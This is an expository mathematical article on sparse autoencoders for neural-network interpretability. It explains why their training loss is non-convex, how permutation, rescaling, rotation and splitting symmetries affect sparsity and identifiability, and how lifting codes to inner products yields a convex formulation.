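# Non-convexity and permutation symmetry in training sparse autoencoders

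## What does a sparse autoencoder fit, and what does convexity promise?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, adopted SAEs because single neurons are hard to read. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its inputs than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of neuron activities. If that hypothesis is right, researchers should look for these directions instead of studying single neurons,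 and an SAE is one way to find them.

Training an SAE adjusts its weights to reduce a single number, the loss. If the loss were convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the starting point would matter little. The loss is not convex, and two runs that start from different random weights can end with different lists of directions.

This is a practical worry because people take a direction from the lists and read it as one of the model's concepts. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two usual ways of doing this, which are to find the inputs on which the direction is most active or to intervene on the model along the direction and see what changes. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used both on a direction that was active mostly on apostrophes, and found that removing it mainly lowered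 the probability the model gave to a following "s". Reading a direction this way assumes that it belongs to the model and is not an accident of one training run. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat agreement between runs as a precondition for anything stronger, since runs that disagree cannot all have recovered the same true concepts.

### The network and its code

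An activation vector x is the list of d numbers the larger network produces at one layer for one input. The SAE has n hidden units, called latents, and n is usually much larger than d. In the run that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely, d was 512 and n was 4,096. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with up to 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4.

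The encoder turns x into a code z, a list of n activities, one per latent. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here eᵢ is the encoder row of latent i, the dot is an inner product, cᵢ and b are biases (constant offsets), and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most activities to zero. The encoder row determines when the latent is active. The decoder is linear, so an active latent adds its decoder row dᵢ, multiplied by its activity, to the reconstruction.

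A latent's direction is thus its decoder row, and the set of all decoder rows is the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues lay out their matrix this way. Many other papers, including the one by Bricken and colleagues, use column vectors and so call the same directions decoder columns. The older literature on sparse coding calls them atoms.

### The loss

In the commonest early version σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and the loss is the average over inputs of

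‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|).

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code, multiplied by a number λ that sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Ideally, the loss would penalize L0, the number of non-zero activations. But L0 changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The loss therefore uses L1 instead.

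Without a constraint on the decoder, training could halve the penalty without changing x̂ by doubling every decoder row and halving every activity. Cunningham and colleagues therefore fix the length of every decoder row at one. An alternative leaves the lengths free and penalizes each latent's activity multiplied by the length of its row. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that for dictionary learning, the older problem that an SAE approximates, the two versions have the same solutions up to scaling.

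Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK version computes eᵢ · x + cᵢ for every latent, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and k sets L0 directly, whereas λ only influenced it. They also dropped the L1 penalty because it pushes every positive activity towards zero, including those that ought to be large. In their experiments, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with the size of the autoencoder. The mathematical drawback is that a tiny change in the weights can alter which latents are in the top k for an input, making its reconstruction jump.

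*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the ReLU and TopK nonlinearities in the same way. Each returns the point in an allowed set that is nearest to the encoder's raw output. For ReLU, the set contains all codes with no negative entries. TopK also requires that at most k entries be nonzero.

### Free codes and computed codes

Dictionary learning is older than the SAE. Olshausen and Field introduced it in neuroscience in 1996, to find structure in small patches of natural images. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, state it as a minimisation over the dictionary and over one code for each of the N training vectors. Leaving aside the bias, and a factor of one half that only rescales λ, the problem is to minimise

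(1/N) Σⱼ [ ‖x⁽ʲ⁾ − Σᵢ zᵢ⁽ʲ⁾dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ⁽ʲ⁾| ], with every dᵢ of length at most one.

There is no encoder here, so the optimiser can choose the code for each input separately. As Hindupur and colleagues write the SAE problem, an SAE minimises the same expression, with the added constraint that a single encoder with shared weights must produce all the codes. So, for any given dictionary, an SAE with an L1 penalty can at best match the loss that freely chosen codes would reach. Nelson and colleagues doubt that it generally does. They cite 2010 work by Gregor and LeCun, in which a network needed a specialised recurrent design to learn good sparse codes, even though the dictionary was known and the network could train on an exact solver's codes.

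Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning methods and gave two reasons for choosing the SAE despite this handicap. The first is scale. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and giving each vector its own free code over 4,096 latents would take about 33 trillion numbers, whereas the SAE has about 4.2 million encoder and decoder weights. The second is that dictionary learning may be too strong. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and a language model is surely not solving that problem inside a layer. A powerful solver might therefore recover features that the model cannot access, whereas an SAE is built much like a layer of the model. This second reason is a judgement about which features a method should recover, and they offer it as a concern, not as a measured failure.

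The distinction matters for any claim about minima, because most of the theory is about free codes. Dorrell, for instance, studies the free-code problem as an idealised target and notes separately which of his reformulations still hold when an encoder computes the codes.

### Convexity and its neighbours

A function f is convex if, for any two points p and q and any t between 0 and 1,

f(tp + (1 − t)q) ≤ t f(p) + (1 − t) f(q).

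A function is convex if, between any two points, it never rises above the straight line that joins its values there. The function u² and the L1 measure are both convex. L0 is not convex, because the codes (1,0) and (0,1) have one non-zero entry each, while their midpoint (½,½) has two. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The codes that ReLU allows form a convex set. The codes that TopK allows with k = 1 do not, because they include (1,0) and (0,1) but not their midpoint.

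A global minimum is a point where the function's value is no higher than anywhere else, while a local minimum only has to be no higher than the points near it. The function (u² − 1)² + u/10 has its global minimum near u = −1 and a slightly higher local minimum near u = +1. At a saddle point, the slope is zero in every direction, but the function rises along some directions and falls along others, as u² − v² does at the origin.

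A function of two blocks of variables is biconvex if it is convex in each block when the other is fixed. An example is (1 − uv)², the reconstruction error of a one-latent linear autoencoder on the input 1, with encoder weight u and decoder weight v. It is a parabola in u when v is fixed (or a constant if v is zero), and the same holds for v when u is fixed. It is not convex in u and v together, since (1,1) and (−1,−1) have error 0 but their midpoint (0,0), a saddle point, has error 1.

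Dictionary learning with an L1 penalty is biconvex in the same sense, with the dictionary as one block and the codes as the other. Mairal and colleagues explain that the classical algorithm uses this structure by alternating between solving for the codes and solving for the dictionary. Each step is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not convex, and they say such methods reach, at best, a stationary point, where no small step gives a first-order improvement.

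A ReLU SAE has only half of this structure. With the encoder fixed, the codes are fixed too, so the problem in the decoder rows is convex as long as the rows are constrained to length at most one. With the decoder fixed, the problem in the encoder is generally not convex. For example, with a single latent, the squared error (1 − max(u,0))² is 1 at u = −1 and u = 0, and 0 at u = 1, so its value at u = 0 lies above the line between the other two points.

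A loss can also be non-convex only because of the coordinates it is written in. For positive u, the function (log u)² is not convex, because it flattens out as u grows. Substituting t = log u turns it into t², which is convex. This is a change of variables, or reparametrisation, and it leaves the values of the loss unchanged. This raises the question of whether a cleverer substitution could make an SAE's loss convex.

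The main guarantee of convexity is that every local minimum is global. Suppose p is a local minimum and some distant point q has a lower value. Between p and q, a convex function stays on or below the straight line joining its values at those two points, and this line slopes downwards from p. Points arbitrarily close to p therefore have lower values, which contradicts p being a local minimum. For the same reason, a smooth convex function has no saddle points.

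A convex function can have more than one minimiser. If p and q both attain the minimum, the function cannot rise above that value on the segment between them, by convexity, or fall below it, so every point on the segment is also a minimiser. The minimisers therefore form a convex, and hence connected, set.

A convex function can have more than one minimiser. For example, (u + v − 1)² is convex, and every point on the line u + v = 1 minimises it. The same can happen in sparse coding with a fixed dictionary. If two latents have the same unit-length decoder row and the input is that row, the loss depends only on the sum of their activities, so every way of dividing the sum between them is equally good. Nelson and colleagues make the general point that, even with the dictionary fixed and L1 in place of L0, several codes may represent an input equally well unless the dictionary meets further conditions.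 A convex loss would therefore have ruled out separate valleys and bad local minima, but it would not by itself have settled whether two runs find the same features.

### A running example

A case small enough to work by hand has two latents and two equally frequent inputs, (1,0) and (0,1). There are no biases, the decoder rows have length one, and the loss is the mean squared error plus λ times the mean L1 norm of the codes, where λ is small and positive.

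If the encoder and decoder are both the identity matrix, latent 1 has encoder row and decoder row (1,0), and latent 2 has (0,1) for both. The input (1,0) produces the code (1,0), and the input (0,1) produces (0,1). Both reconstructions are exact and each code has L1 norm 1, so the loss is λ.

Shrinking the activities slightly lowers the loss. If the encoder is scaled by a factor a, each input activates its latent at strength a, and the loss becomes (1 − a)² + λa. This is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2, where it equals λ − λ²/4. With λ = 0.2, the activities drop to 0.9 and the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.19. Mairal and colleagues give the general rule, called soft-thresholding. When the dictionary rows are orthogonal, the best L1-penalised code moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets those smaller than that amount to zero. Gao and colleagues objected to this bias. A TopK autoencoder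 with k = 1 does not have it, and the identity weights already give a loss of exactly zero.

No weights give a loss below λ − λ²/4 in the penalised version. The decoder rows have length one, so a code whose activities sum to s gives a reconstruction of length at most s. Both inputs also have length one, so when s ≤ 1 the error on each input is at least (1 − s)² and the loss is at least (1 − s)² + λs, the expression just minimised. When s > 1, the penalty alone exceeds λ. The shrunken identity is therefore a global minimum, and swapping the two latents gives another.

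## Which changes to the weights leave the loss equal, and what do they do to sparsity?

Swapping the two latents of the running example gives a second global minimum. The swap is one of several ways to change an SAE's weights without changing its reconstructions. Some of these changes affect the code differently from others, so it matters which of them alter the value of a given penalty. A change is a symmetry of the loss if it leaves the loss unchanged for all training data.

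The table applies each change to the running example, starting from the pair of identity matrices, where the error is 0 and every code has an L1 norm of 1 and an L0 of 1. The figures are for an input that activates the altered latents. The last column is for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and decoder rows of length one.

| Change | Squared error | L1 | L0 | Does the SAE's loss stay equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
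| Swap the latents, encoder and decoder together | 0 | 1 | 1, in the other position | Yes |
| Swap the decoder rows alone | 0 → 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Flip the sign of a decoder row and of its activity | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ruled out: ReLU allows no negative activity |
| Halve a latent's activity and double its decoder row | 0 | 1 → ½ | 1 | Ruled out: the rows have fixed length |
| Turn the codes by 45 degrees, in a linear autoencoder | 0 | 1 → 1.41 | 1 → 2 | No |
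| Split a latent into two proportional parts | 0 | 1 | 1 → 2 | Yes, if there is a spare latent |
| Split a latent by input, with one part active at a time | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes, if there is a spare latent and the encoder can separate the inputs |

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) model activation vectors as sparse non-negative mixtures of unknown feature directions. They count the directions as identifiable if the data determine them up to three of these changes: permutation, rescaling and splitting.

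### Reordering the latents

Reordering an SAE's latents leaves the loss unchanged if each latent's encoder row, bias and decoder row move together. Each latent still computes the same activity and adds the same vector to the reconstruction, which is a sum and so doesn't depend on the order of its terms. L1 and L0 are also sums with one term per latent, so sparsity doesn't change either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calls penalties of this form "separable". A TopK SAE selects latents by the size of their activity, so reordering has no effect there either, except perhaps in how the SAE breaks ties.

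In the running example, the swapped SAE turns the input (1,0) into the code (0,1), where the original gave (1,0). Both codes have one non-zero entry and an L1 norm of 1. The swap preserves the loss only if it moves the encoder and decoder together. If only the decoder rows change places, the input (1,0) still produces the code (1,0), but the decoder now turns that code into (0,1). The squared error is then 1² + 1² = 2 for each of the two inputs, so the loss rises from λ to 2 + λ.

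Two SAEs that differ only in the order of their latents have equal loss and equal sparsity. On each input, they produce the same activities in different positions, so the pattern of non-zero entries differs, but the average L0, the number of dead latents and the firing rate of the busiest latent are the same. Only a comparison that relies on the numbering of the latents can tell the two apart, and such a comparison is badly misleading. For example, the codes (1,0) and (0,1) have a cosine similarity of zero, although they describe the same input using the same direction.

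The latents of an SAE with n distinct latents can be ordered in n! ways. The running example has two orderings. For the 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues analysed, n! has 13,020 digits, and for 131,072 latents it is about 10^613,841 by Stirling's approximation.

There are more equivalent copies when a latent's activity can be negative. Flipping the signs of both the activity and the latent's decoder row leaves their product, the activity's absolute value and the number of non-zero entries unchanged. Each of the n latents has two possible signs, so there are 2ⁿn! copies, or about 10^653,298 for 131,072 latents. In *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, Wu and Yu (2018) conclude from this symmetry that the L1 objective has at least 2ⁿn! local minima in dictionary learning with exact reconstruction and as many atoms as dimensions. Any method that relies on this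 objective can, at best, recover the true dictionary up to the order and signs of its atoms.

ReLU forbids negative activities, which removes sign flips from the count of equivalent solutions. Chen and colleagues justify non-negative coefficients by arguing that the opposite of a feature's direction often stands for a quite different or even contradictory concept. The restriction is a drawback when a quantity does vary in both directions. Dorrell cites work by Sun and colleagues on latents that are active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs. Under non-negative activation functions, these latents came in pairs with opposite decoder rows. The pairs disappeared under AbsoluteTopK, which restores the sign symmetry by keeping the activities of largest absolute value, whatever their sign.

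Identical latents reduce the number of distinct permuted copies, because swapping them changes nothing. For example, *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) derives the best dictionary for very sparse data built from two sets of feature directions. To leading order, the loss is smallest when the dictionary holds both sets and fills its remaining columns with zeros. Any permutation of the columns does equally well, but swapping zero columns doesn't change the dictionary. With two different nonzero columns and two zero columns, there are 4!/2! = 12 distinct copies instead of 24.

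Theorems about agreement between SAEs have to allow for these changes to the weights. Nelson and colleagues consider two trained SAEs that both reconstruct every input to within a small error, with codes that are least-squares solutions for whichever latents are active. They prove that, under further assumptions, a signed permutation (a renumbering of the latents combined with sign flips) brings the two dictionaries and the two sets of codes close together. Without the signed permutation, the statement would be false even for an SAE and a reordered copy of itself.

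### Rescaling a latent

For a positive number s, ReLU(su) equals s·ReLU(u). Multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by s therefore multiplies its activity by s, and dividing its decoder row by s then leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. L0 is also unchanged, because the latent is active on the same inputs, but the latent's contribution to L1 is multiplied by s.

If the row lengths are free and the penalty is plain L1, scaling both latents of the running example by a factor s between 0 and 1 lowers the loss from λ to λs. The loss then has no minimum, because it approaches zero as s shrinks, but at s = 0 the latents are off and the reconstruction fails.

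Besides fixed row lengths and the norm-weighted penalty, there is a third repair, which penalises squares. Let A be a latent's activity summed over all training inputs, and let r be the length of its decoder row. Up to constants, the penalty on that latent can be any of these:

- A, with r held at 1
- A·r, with r free
- ½(A² + r²), with r free

Rescaling turns A into sA and r into r/s. The product A·r does not change, so the second penalty is the same at every scaling, and choosing the scaling with r = 1 gives the first penalty. The third becomes ½(s²A² + r²/s²), which is smallest at s² = r/A, where it equals A·r. All three penalties are therefore equal once each latent has its best scale. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, gave this argument for matrix factorisation with general norms. Dorrell applies it to the losses in use for SAEs, and notes that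 it still holds when a ReLU encoder computes the codes, again because ReLU commutes with positive scaling.

The penalties differ in how they constrain each latent's scale. Fixing r at 1 prevents rescaling. The norm-weighted penalty A·r allows it, but rescaling no longer lowers the loss, so each latent has a curve of equally good scalings. The squared penalty is smallest at the single point on that curve where A = r.

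Two losses with the same minima can still give different results in training. Templeton and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, reported improvements after moving from unit-length rows to the norm-weighted penalty. Dorrell infers that the gain must come from better optimisation, because the two losses have the same minima up to scaling. The inference is sound if the rest of the training set-up stayed the same.

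A latent can't be rescaled freely if a single vector serves as both its encoder row and its decoder row. Lengthening that vector by a factor s, and multiplying the bias by s to match, multiplies the latent's contribution by s², and no other parameter can cancel the change. Chen and colleagues tie the weights this way but add a separate output scale for each latent. With ReLU, this scale can be divided by s² to cancel the change, which restores the freedom to rescale.

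In a TopK SAE, rescaling one latent can change which latents the SAE keeps. For example, with identity weights, k = 1 and the input (1, 0.9), the SAE keeps latent 1, and the squared error is 0.81. Doubling the encoder row of latent 2 and halving its decoder row raises its value from 0.9 to 1.8, so the SAE keeps latent 2 instead, and the error rises to 1. Rescaling is certain to leave the loss unchanged only if all latents are scaled by the same factor, along with their encoder biases.

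Comparing the raw L1 norms of two SAEs is of little use unless the lengths of their decoder rows are known. An SAE with half the L1 norm of another may just have decoder rows twice as long. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) therefore rescale every decoder row to length one, and the activations inversely, before measuring anything.

### Rotating the code

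A linear autoencoder has no function σ and, in its simplest form, no penalty. Without biases, its code is z = Ex and its reconstruction is Dᵀz, where the rows of E and D are the encoder and decoder rows. For any invertible n × n matrix M, replacing E by ME and Dᵀ by DᵀM⁻¹ does not change the reconstruction, because M⁻¹ and M cancel in the product. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) makes the same point about factorising a matrix into a dictionary and a set of sources, which is that the data do not determine a unique factorisation without a further constraint or penalty.

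Renumbering, rescaling and rotation are all special choices of M. Suppose M rotates every code in the running example by 45 degrees. The input (1,0), whose code was (1,0), now has the code (0.71, 0.71), and the input (0,1) has the code (−0.71, 0.71). The decoder applies the opposite rotation, so both reconstructions remain exact. But the L1 norm of each code rises from 1 to 1.41, and its L0 from 1 to 2. A loss that measures only reconstruction error is the same for both solutions, even though each latent stands for a single input before the rotation and responds to both inputs after it.

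L2 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of all squared weights to the loss, is a natural remedy to try. It rules out most choices of M. In the running example, the identity matrices have a sum of squares of 2 + 2 = 4, and doubling the encoder while halving the decoder raises the sum to 8.5. But a rotation preserves lengths, so the rotated matrices still give 4. Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved in general that the only freedom left at the global minima of the L2-regularised loss is the choice of an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection. For n latents, this reduces the number of free parameters from n² to n(n−1)/2, which still leaves a continuous family of solutions for any n above one.

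Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed the rotation symmetry by giving each latent a different L2 penalty weight. They assume that the penalties are not too large and that the data have a different variance along each principal component (the orthogonal directions that account for the most variance). Under these assumptions, the latents at every global minimum correspond to the principal components in order of variance, and only their signs remain free. Unequal penalties also break the renumbering symmetry, because exchanging two latents changes the total penalty. An L1 penalty with one λ for all latents preserves the renumbering symmetry.

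Their method can't replace an SAE, though, because it finds principal components. These are orthogonal, so there can't be more of them than input dimensions. They also depend only on the data's mean squared projection along each direction. In the running example this is ½ along every direction, so it can't be used to identify the axes (1,0) and (0,1).

An L1 penalty favors codes that lie along the axes. If the codes of the running example are rotated by an angle θ, their L1 norm becomes |cos θ| + |sin θ|. A 10-degree rotation raises it from 1 to 1.16, and it returns to 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations only swap the latents and flip signs. Together with the corresponding reflections, they make up the eight copies that 2ⁿn! gives for n = 2 latents.

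For any number of latents, a linear map that preserves the L1 norm of every code can only renumber latents and flip signs. The codes with an L1 norm of at most 1 fill a diamond (or its higher-dimensional counterpart) whose corners are the codes with a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1. The map must carry this diamond onto itself, and its corners onto corners. The L1 penalty thus reduces the continuous family of rotations to a finite set of separate copies of each solution. Other maps may leave the average L1 norm equal on a particular dataset, but only by coincidence.

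Non-negativity also breaks the rotational symmetry, but for a different reason. ReLU would replace the −0.71 in the second rotated code with zero, so the decoder would reconstruct the input (0,1) as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½. An encoder with biases could shift the rotated codes up until no entry is negative, and the decoder could subtract the shift. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the data. Dorrell and colleagues study autoencoders with biases and non-negative codes that reconstruct the data exactly while minimizing the sum of squared activities and squared weights. They prove that the optimal latents recover the underlying sources if and only if the source values spread widely enough to enclose a certain ellipse and touch its boundary only along the source axes. Otherwise the optimum mixes the sources. So non-negativity removes the free choice among rotations, but does not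 by itself guarantee that the unmixed code minimizes the loss.

### Splitting a latent

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so splitting one requires a spare, such as a dead latent. The split copies the original latent's decoder row to the spare, then multiplies the original encoder row and bias by a fraction α for the original latent and by 1 − α for the spare. An activity of z becomes two activities, αz and (1 − α)z. The error and L1 depend only on the sum of the activities when two latents share a decoder row, so both are unchanged. But L0 rises by one on every input where the original latent was active.

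If the running example has a third latent, splitting latent 1 in half gives the input (1,0) the code (½, 0, ½). The error is 0, the L1 norm is 1 and L0 is 2. Unlike reordering, splitting changes the sparsity while leaving the loss equal. In principle, an SAE with as many spare latents as active ones could double its average L0 without changing its loss. L1 is the same before and after the split, so it can't substitute for L0 here.

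The fraction α can take any value between 0 and 1, so the split solutions form a continuous family. The spare latent is dead at α = 1 and the original latent is dead at α = 0, so having a spare latent connects some reordered copies of the solution by a path of equal loss.

An L0 penalty would increase with the split and raise the loss. With TopK, the split raises the loss only when k is too small to keep every active latent. With k = 1, the split SAE keeps one of the two halves, reconstructs (1,0) as (½, 0) and incurs a squared error of ¼. With k = 2, it keeps both and reconstructs the input exactly, so a TopK SAE with a large enough k can split latents as freely as an L1-penalised one.

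A latent can also split by input. In the model of Suvorikova and colleagues, the parts share the original decoder row, and each input that activated the original latent activates exactly one part, just as strongly. Error, L1 and L0 therefore don't change. This split is always possible in dictionary learning with free codes, but an SAE can make it only if its encoder can separate the groups of inputs.

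Every part has exactly the original direction in both kinds of split, so comparing decoder rows can't distinguish them, but comparing activities can. Suvorikova and colleagues measure the similarity of two latents by the cosine between their activities across all inputs. When a latent is divided by input, the similarity between the original and a part is the square root of that part's share of the original's mean squared activity, so two equal parts each score 0.71. The parts of a proportional split each score 1, because the cosine ignores scale.

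All of this requires the parts to keep the same direction. With decoder rows of length one, the L1 norm of a code is the total length of the steps that lead from the bias b to the reconstruction. A proportional split divides one step into two shorter ones along the same line, so the total length stays the same. The 45-degree rotation replaced a step of length 1 with two steps of length 0.71 at right angles, which raised the total to 1.41. Dorrell uses this to show that when latents are plentiful, L1 favours replacing two latents that point in different directions with a new latent aligned with the activation vector, which can fit it equally well at a lower L1 norm.

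In the SAE literature, "feature splitting" usually means that a larger SAE has several specific latents where a smaller one had a single general latent. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that larger SAEs replaced a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) with separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. These latents can have different directions, and adding them can lower the loss, as Dorrell's argument explains, so this kind of splitting is not a symmetry.

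## Why is the loss not convex, and can a change of variables make it convex?

Reordering an SAE's latents leaves its loss unchanged, but averaging the original and reordered weights usually gives a higher loss, which could not happen if the loss were convex. Even with a single latent, where there is nothing to reorder, the loss is non-convex because the decoder multiplies the code.

### Products and averages

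With one latent, a single input equal to 1, a decoder weight d and an activity z that can vary freely, the squared error is (1 − dz)², which has the same form as the earlier biconvex example. A smooth function is convex only if its matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalue at any point. Here the matrix has diagonal entries 2z² and 2d², and both off-diagonal entries are 4dz − 2. At d = z = 0 the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −2, so the eigenvalues are 2 and −2 and the error is not convex. Moving away from this point, the error rises from 1 along the line d = −z, where it equals (1 + z²)², and initially falls along the line d = z, where it equals (1 − z²)².

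The matrix also has eigenvalues of opposite signs away from the origin, wherever dz is below ⅓ or above 1, because its determinant is negative there. An L1 penalty does not help, because for positive activities it equals λz, which has no curvature. A squared penalty μ(d² + z²) adds 2μ to both eigenvalues. Cancelling the eigenvalue of −2 at the origin requires μ ≥ 1, but then the penalised error is smallest at d = z = 0, where the latent is dead.

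The other proof uses the running example. Halfway between the identity weights and their swapped copy, every encoder row and every decoder row is (½, ½). The input (1,0) produces the code (½, ½), which the decoder turns into ½(½, ½) + ½(½, ½) = (½, ½). The input (0,1) gives the same code and reconstruction. Both squared errors are ¼ + ¼ = ½ and both codes have an L1 norm of 1, so the loss at the midpoint is ½ + λ. The loss is λ at both endpoints, so a convex loss could not exceed λ at the midpoint.

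The rows at the midpoint have length 0.71, so this proof works only if rows can have any length up to one. Rows of length exactly one do not form a convex set. Rescaling the midpoint rows to length one would not bring the loss back to 0, because both latents would still point along the diagonal, and every point on the diagonal has a squared error of at least ½ for either input. A TopK SAE with k = 1 does worse at the midpoint. It keeps one of the two tied latents and reconstructs both inputs as (¼, ¼), so its loss rises from 0 to 0.625. Dorrell and colleagues use the same averaging argument for a linear readout of neural activity. They swap two neurons and average the two exact solutions, which replaces both target values with their mean.

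Averaging the parameters over all n! orders of the n latents gives every latent the mean encoder row, the mean bias and the mean decoder row. The n latents are then identical, and together they can represent only what one latent can. Every order has the same loss, so if the loss were convex, its value at the average could not be higher. One latent would then do as well as n, so the loss is non-convex on any dataset where n latents can do better than one.

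### New coordinates

The function (log u)², whose only minimiser is u = 1, became convex after the substitution t = log u. The function (u² − 1)² has two minimisers, −1 and 1, and no continuous substitution u = φ(t) whose values cover the whole real line can make it convex. Such a substitution would have φ(t₁) = −1 and φ(t₂) = 1 for some t₁ and t₂, so by continuity φ(t) = 0 somewhere between them. The function equals 1 at that point, but a convex function that is 0 at both t₁ and t₂ cannot be positive between them.

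The same argument applies to an SAE, in more dimensions. Let L be the loss as a function of the weights w, and suppose that a change of variables w = φ(v) gives a function g(v) = L(φ(v)) that is convex on a convex set of values v. Suppose also that φ is continuous and that every setting of the weights is φ(v) for at least one v. Then φ maps the minimisers of g to minimisers of L and reaches all of them. The minimisers of g form a connected set because g is convex, and a continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set, so the minimisers of L must also form a connected set. If the reordered copies of the best solution are isolated from one another, the minimisers of L are not connected, so no such φ exists.

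The proof makes few assumptions about φ. φ need not be differentiable everywhere, several values of v can give the same weights, and v can have many more entries than w, so adding redundant parameters does not avoid the conclusion. Replacing the loss with its logarithm, or with any other increasing function of it, does not avoid the conclusion either, because this does not change the minimisers.

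What the proof does need is that the copies are isolated, and in the running example this can be checked by hand. By the earlier lower bound on the loss, an SAE reaches the minimum of λ − λ²/4 only if it meets two conditions on each input:

- The activities sum to 1 − λ/2.
- The reconstruction points in the direction of the input and has length 1 − λ/2.

Decoder rows have length one, so a reconstruction can be as long as the sum of the activities only if the decoder rows of all active latents point in the same direction. Every latent that is active on (1,0) must therefore have the decoder row (1,0), and every latent that is active on (0,1) must have the row (0,1), so no latent can be active on both inputs. With two latents, one must be active on each input, and there are exactly two ways to assign them.

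The example thus has exactly two minimisers, where a minimiser is a dictionary together with its codes. Each one corresponds to many encoder weights. The latent for (1,0) must be off on (0,1), and ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so its encoder row can be (1 − λ/2, −t) for any t ≥ 0. Each minimiser is therefore a connected set in weight space rather than a single point. The proof requires only that the two sets do not touch, and they don't because their decoder rows differ.

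This holds for every λ below 2. When λ ≥ 2, the best code is zero on both inputs, so the decoder rows no longer affect the loss, and the minimisers form one connected set. This removes the obstacle to convexity, but it also makes the autoencoder useless, since both inputs get the same code.

### Ways around the argument

An SAE may have spare latents that connect its reordered copies by paths of equal loss. The set of minimisers can then be connected, and if it is, the argument does not settle whether a change of variables can make the loss convex. Whether the minimisers are connected in practice is a separate question.

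A second option is to fix the order of the latents. In the running example, one could require the first entry of latent 1's decoder row to be at least as large as that of latent 2's. This keeps only one of the two copies, so a change of variables no longer has to cover the whole weight space. Removing the copies is not enough to make the loss convex, since the one-latent loss has no copies but still has a saddle point. The ordering also leaves any inferior local minima in place, and a continuous change of variables with a continuous inverse cannot remove them. Such a change maps nearby points to nearby points, so a local minimum stays a local minimum, and every local minimum of a convex function is global.

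The remaining option is to describe a solution by a quantity that does not depend on how the latents are numbered. Mathematicians call this lifting, because the new quantity usually has many more entries than the old one.

### Lifting the codes

Dorrell works out the lifting for dictionary learning with non-negative free codes. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the N activation vectors, Z the matrix whose columns are their codes, and D the matrix of decoder rows. It is convenient to write μ for λ/2. The starting point is the squared form of the penalty, which has the same minima as the usual one up to scaling:

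(1/N) [ ‖X − DᵀZ‖² + μ Σᵢ (rᵢ² + Aᵢ²) ]

Here rᵢ is the row length of latent i and Aᵢ is its summed activity. Dorrell's version also has a bias, which in effect subtracts the average over inputs from X and Z in the first term. The running example has no bias, so the formulas here omit it.

The first step is to remove the dictionary. With the codes fixed, the expression is an ordinary quadratic function of D with a single minimum, the solution of a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights):

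Dᵀ = X(μI + ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ

Substituting this back leaves a loss in the codes alone. The codes enter it only through their inner products, which fill the N × N matrix Q = ZᵀZ. The entry Qⱼₖ is the inner product of the codes for inputs j and k. The sum of the squared totals Aᵢ² equals the sum of all entries of Q, and the loss becomes

(μ/N) { Tr[(μI + Q)⁻¹XᵀX] + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ },

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

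Renumbering the latents permutes the entries of every code in the same way, so it leaves all inner products unchanged. In the running example, the original and swapped solutions both have Q = (1 − μ)I, and the formula gives 2μ − μ² for both, which equals λ − λ²/4 as before. Because the two solutions have the same Q, averaging them in Q no longer changes the loss.

The loss is also convex in Q. The sum of the entries is linear, so only the trace term needs checking. With one input of length one, Q is a single number q = z² and the whole loss is μ[1/(μ + q) + q]. The trace term gives the curve 1/(μ + q), which is convex for q ≥ 0. Dorrell proves the general case by showing that the second derivative along any straight line from any Q is never negative. The one-input case also explains the saddle point at d = z = 0. That point becomes q = 0, at the edge of the allowed range, where for μ < 1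 the loss slopes down towards its minimum at q = 1 − μ.

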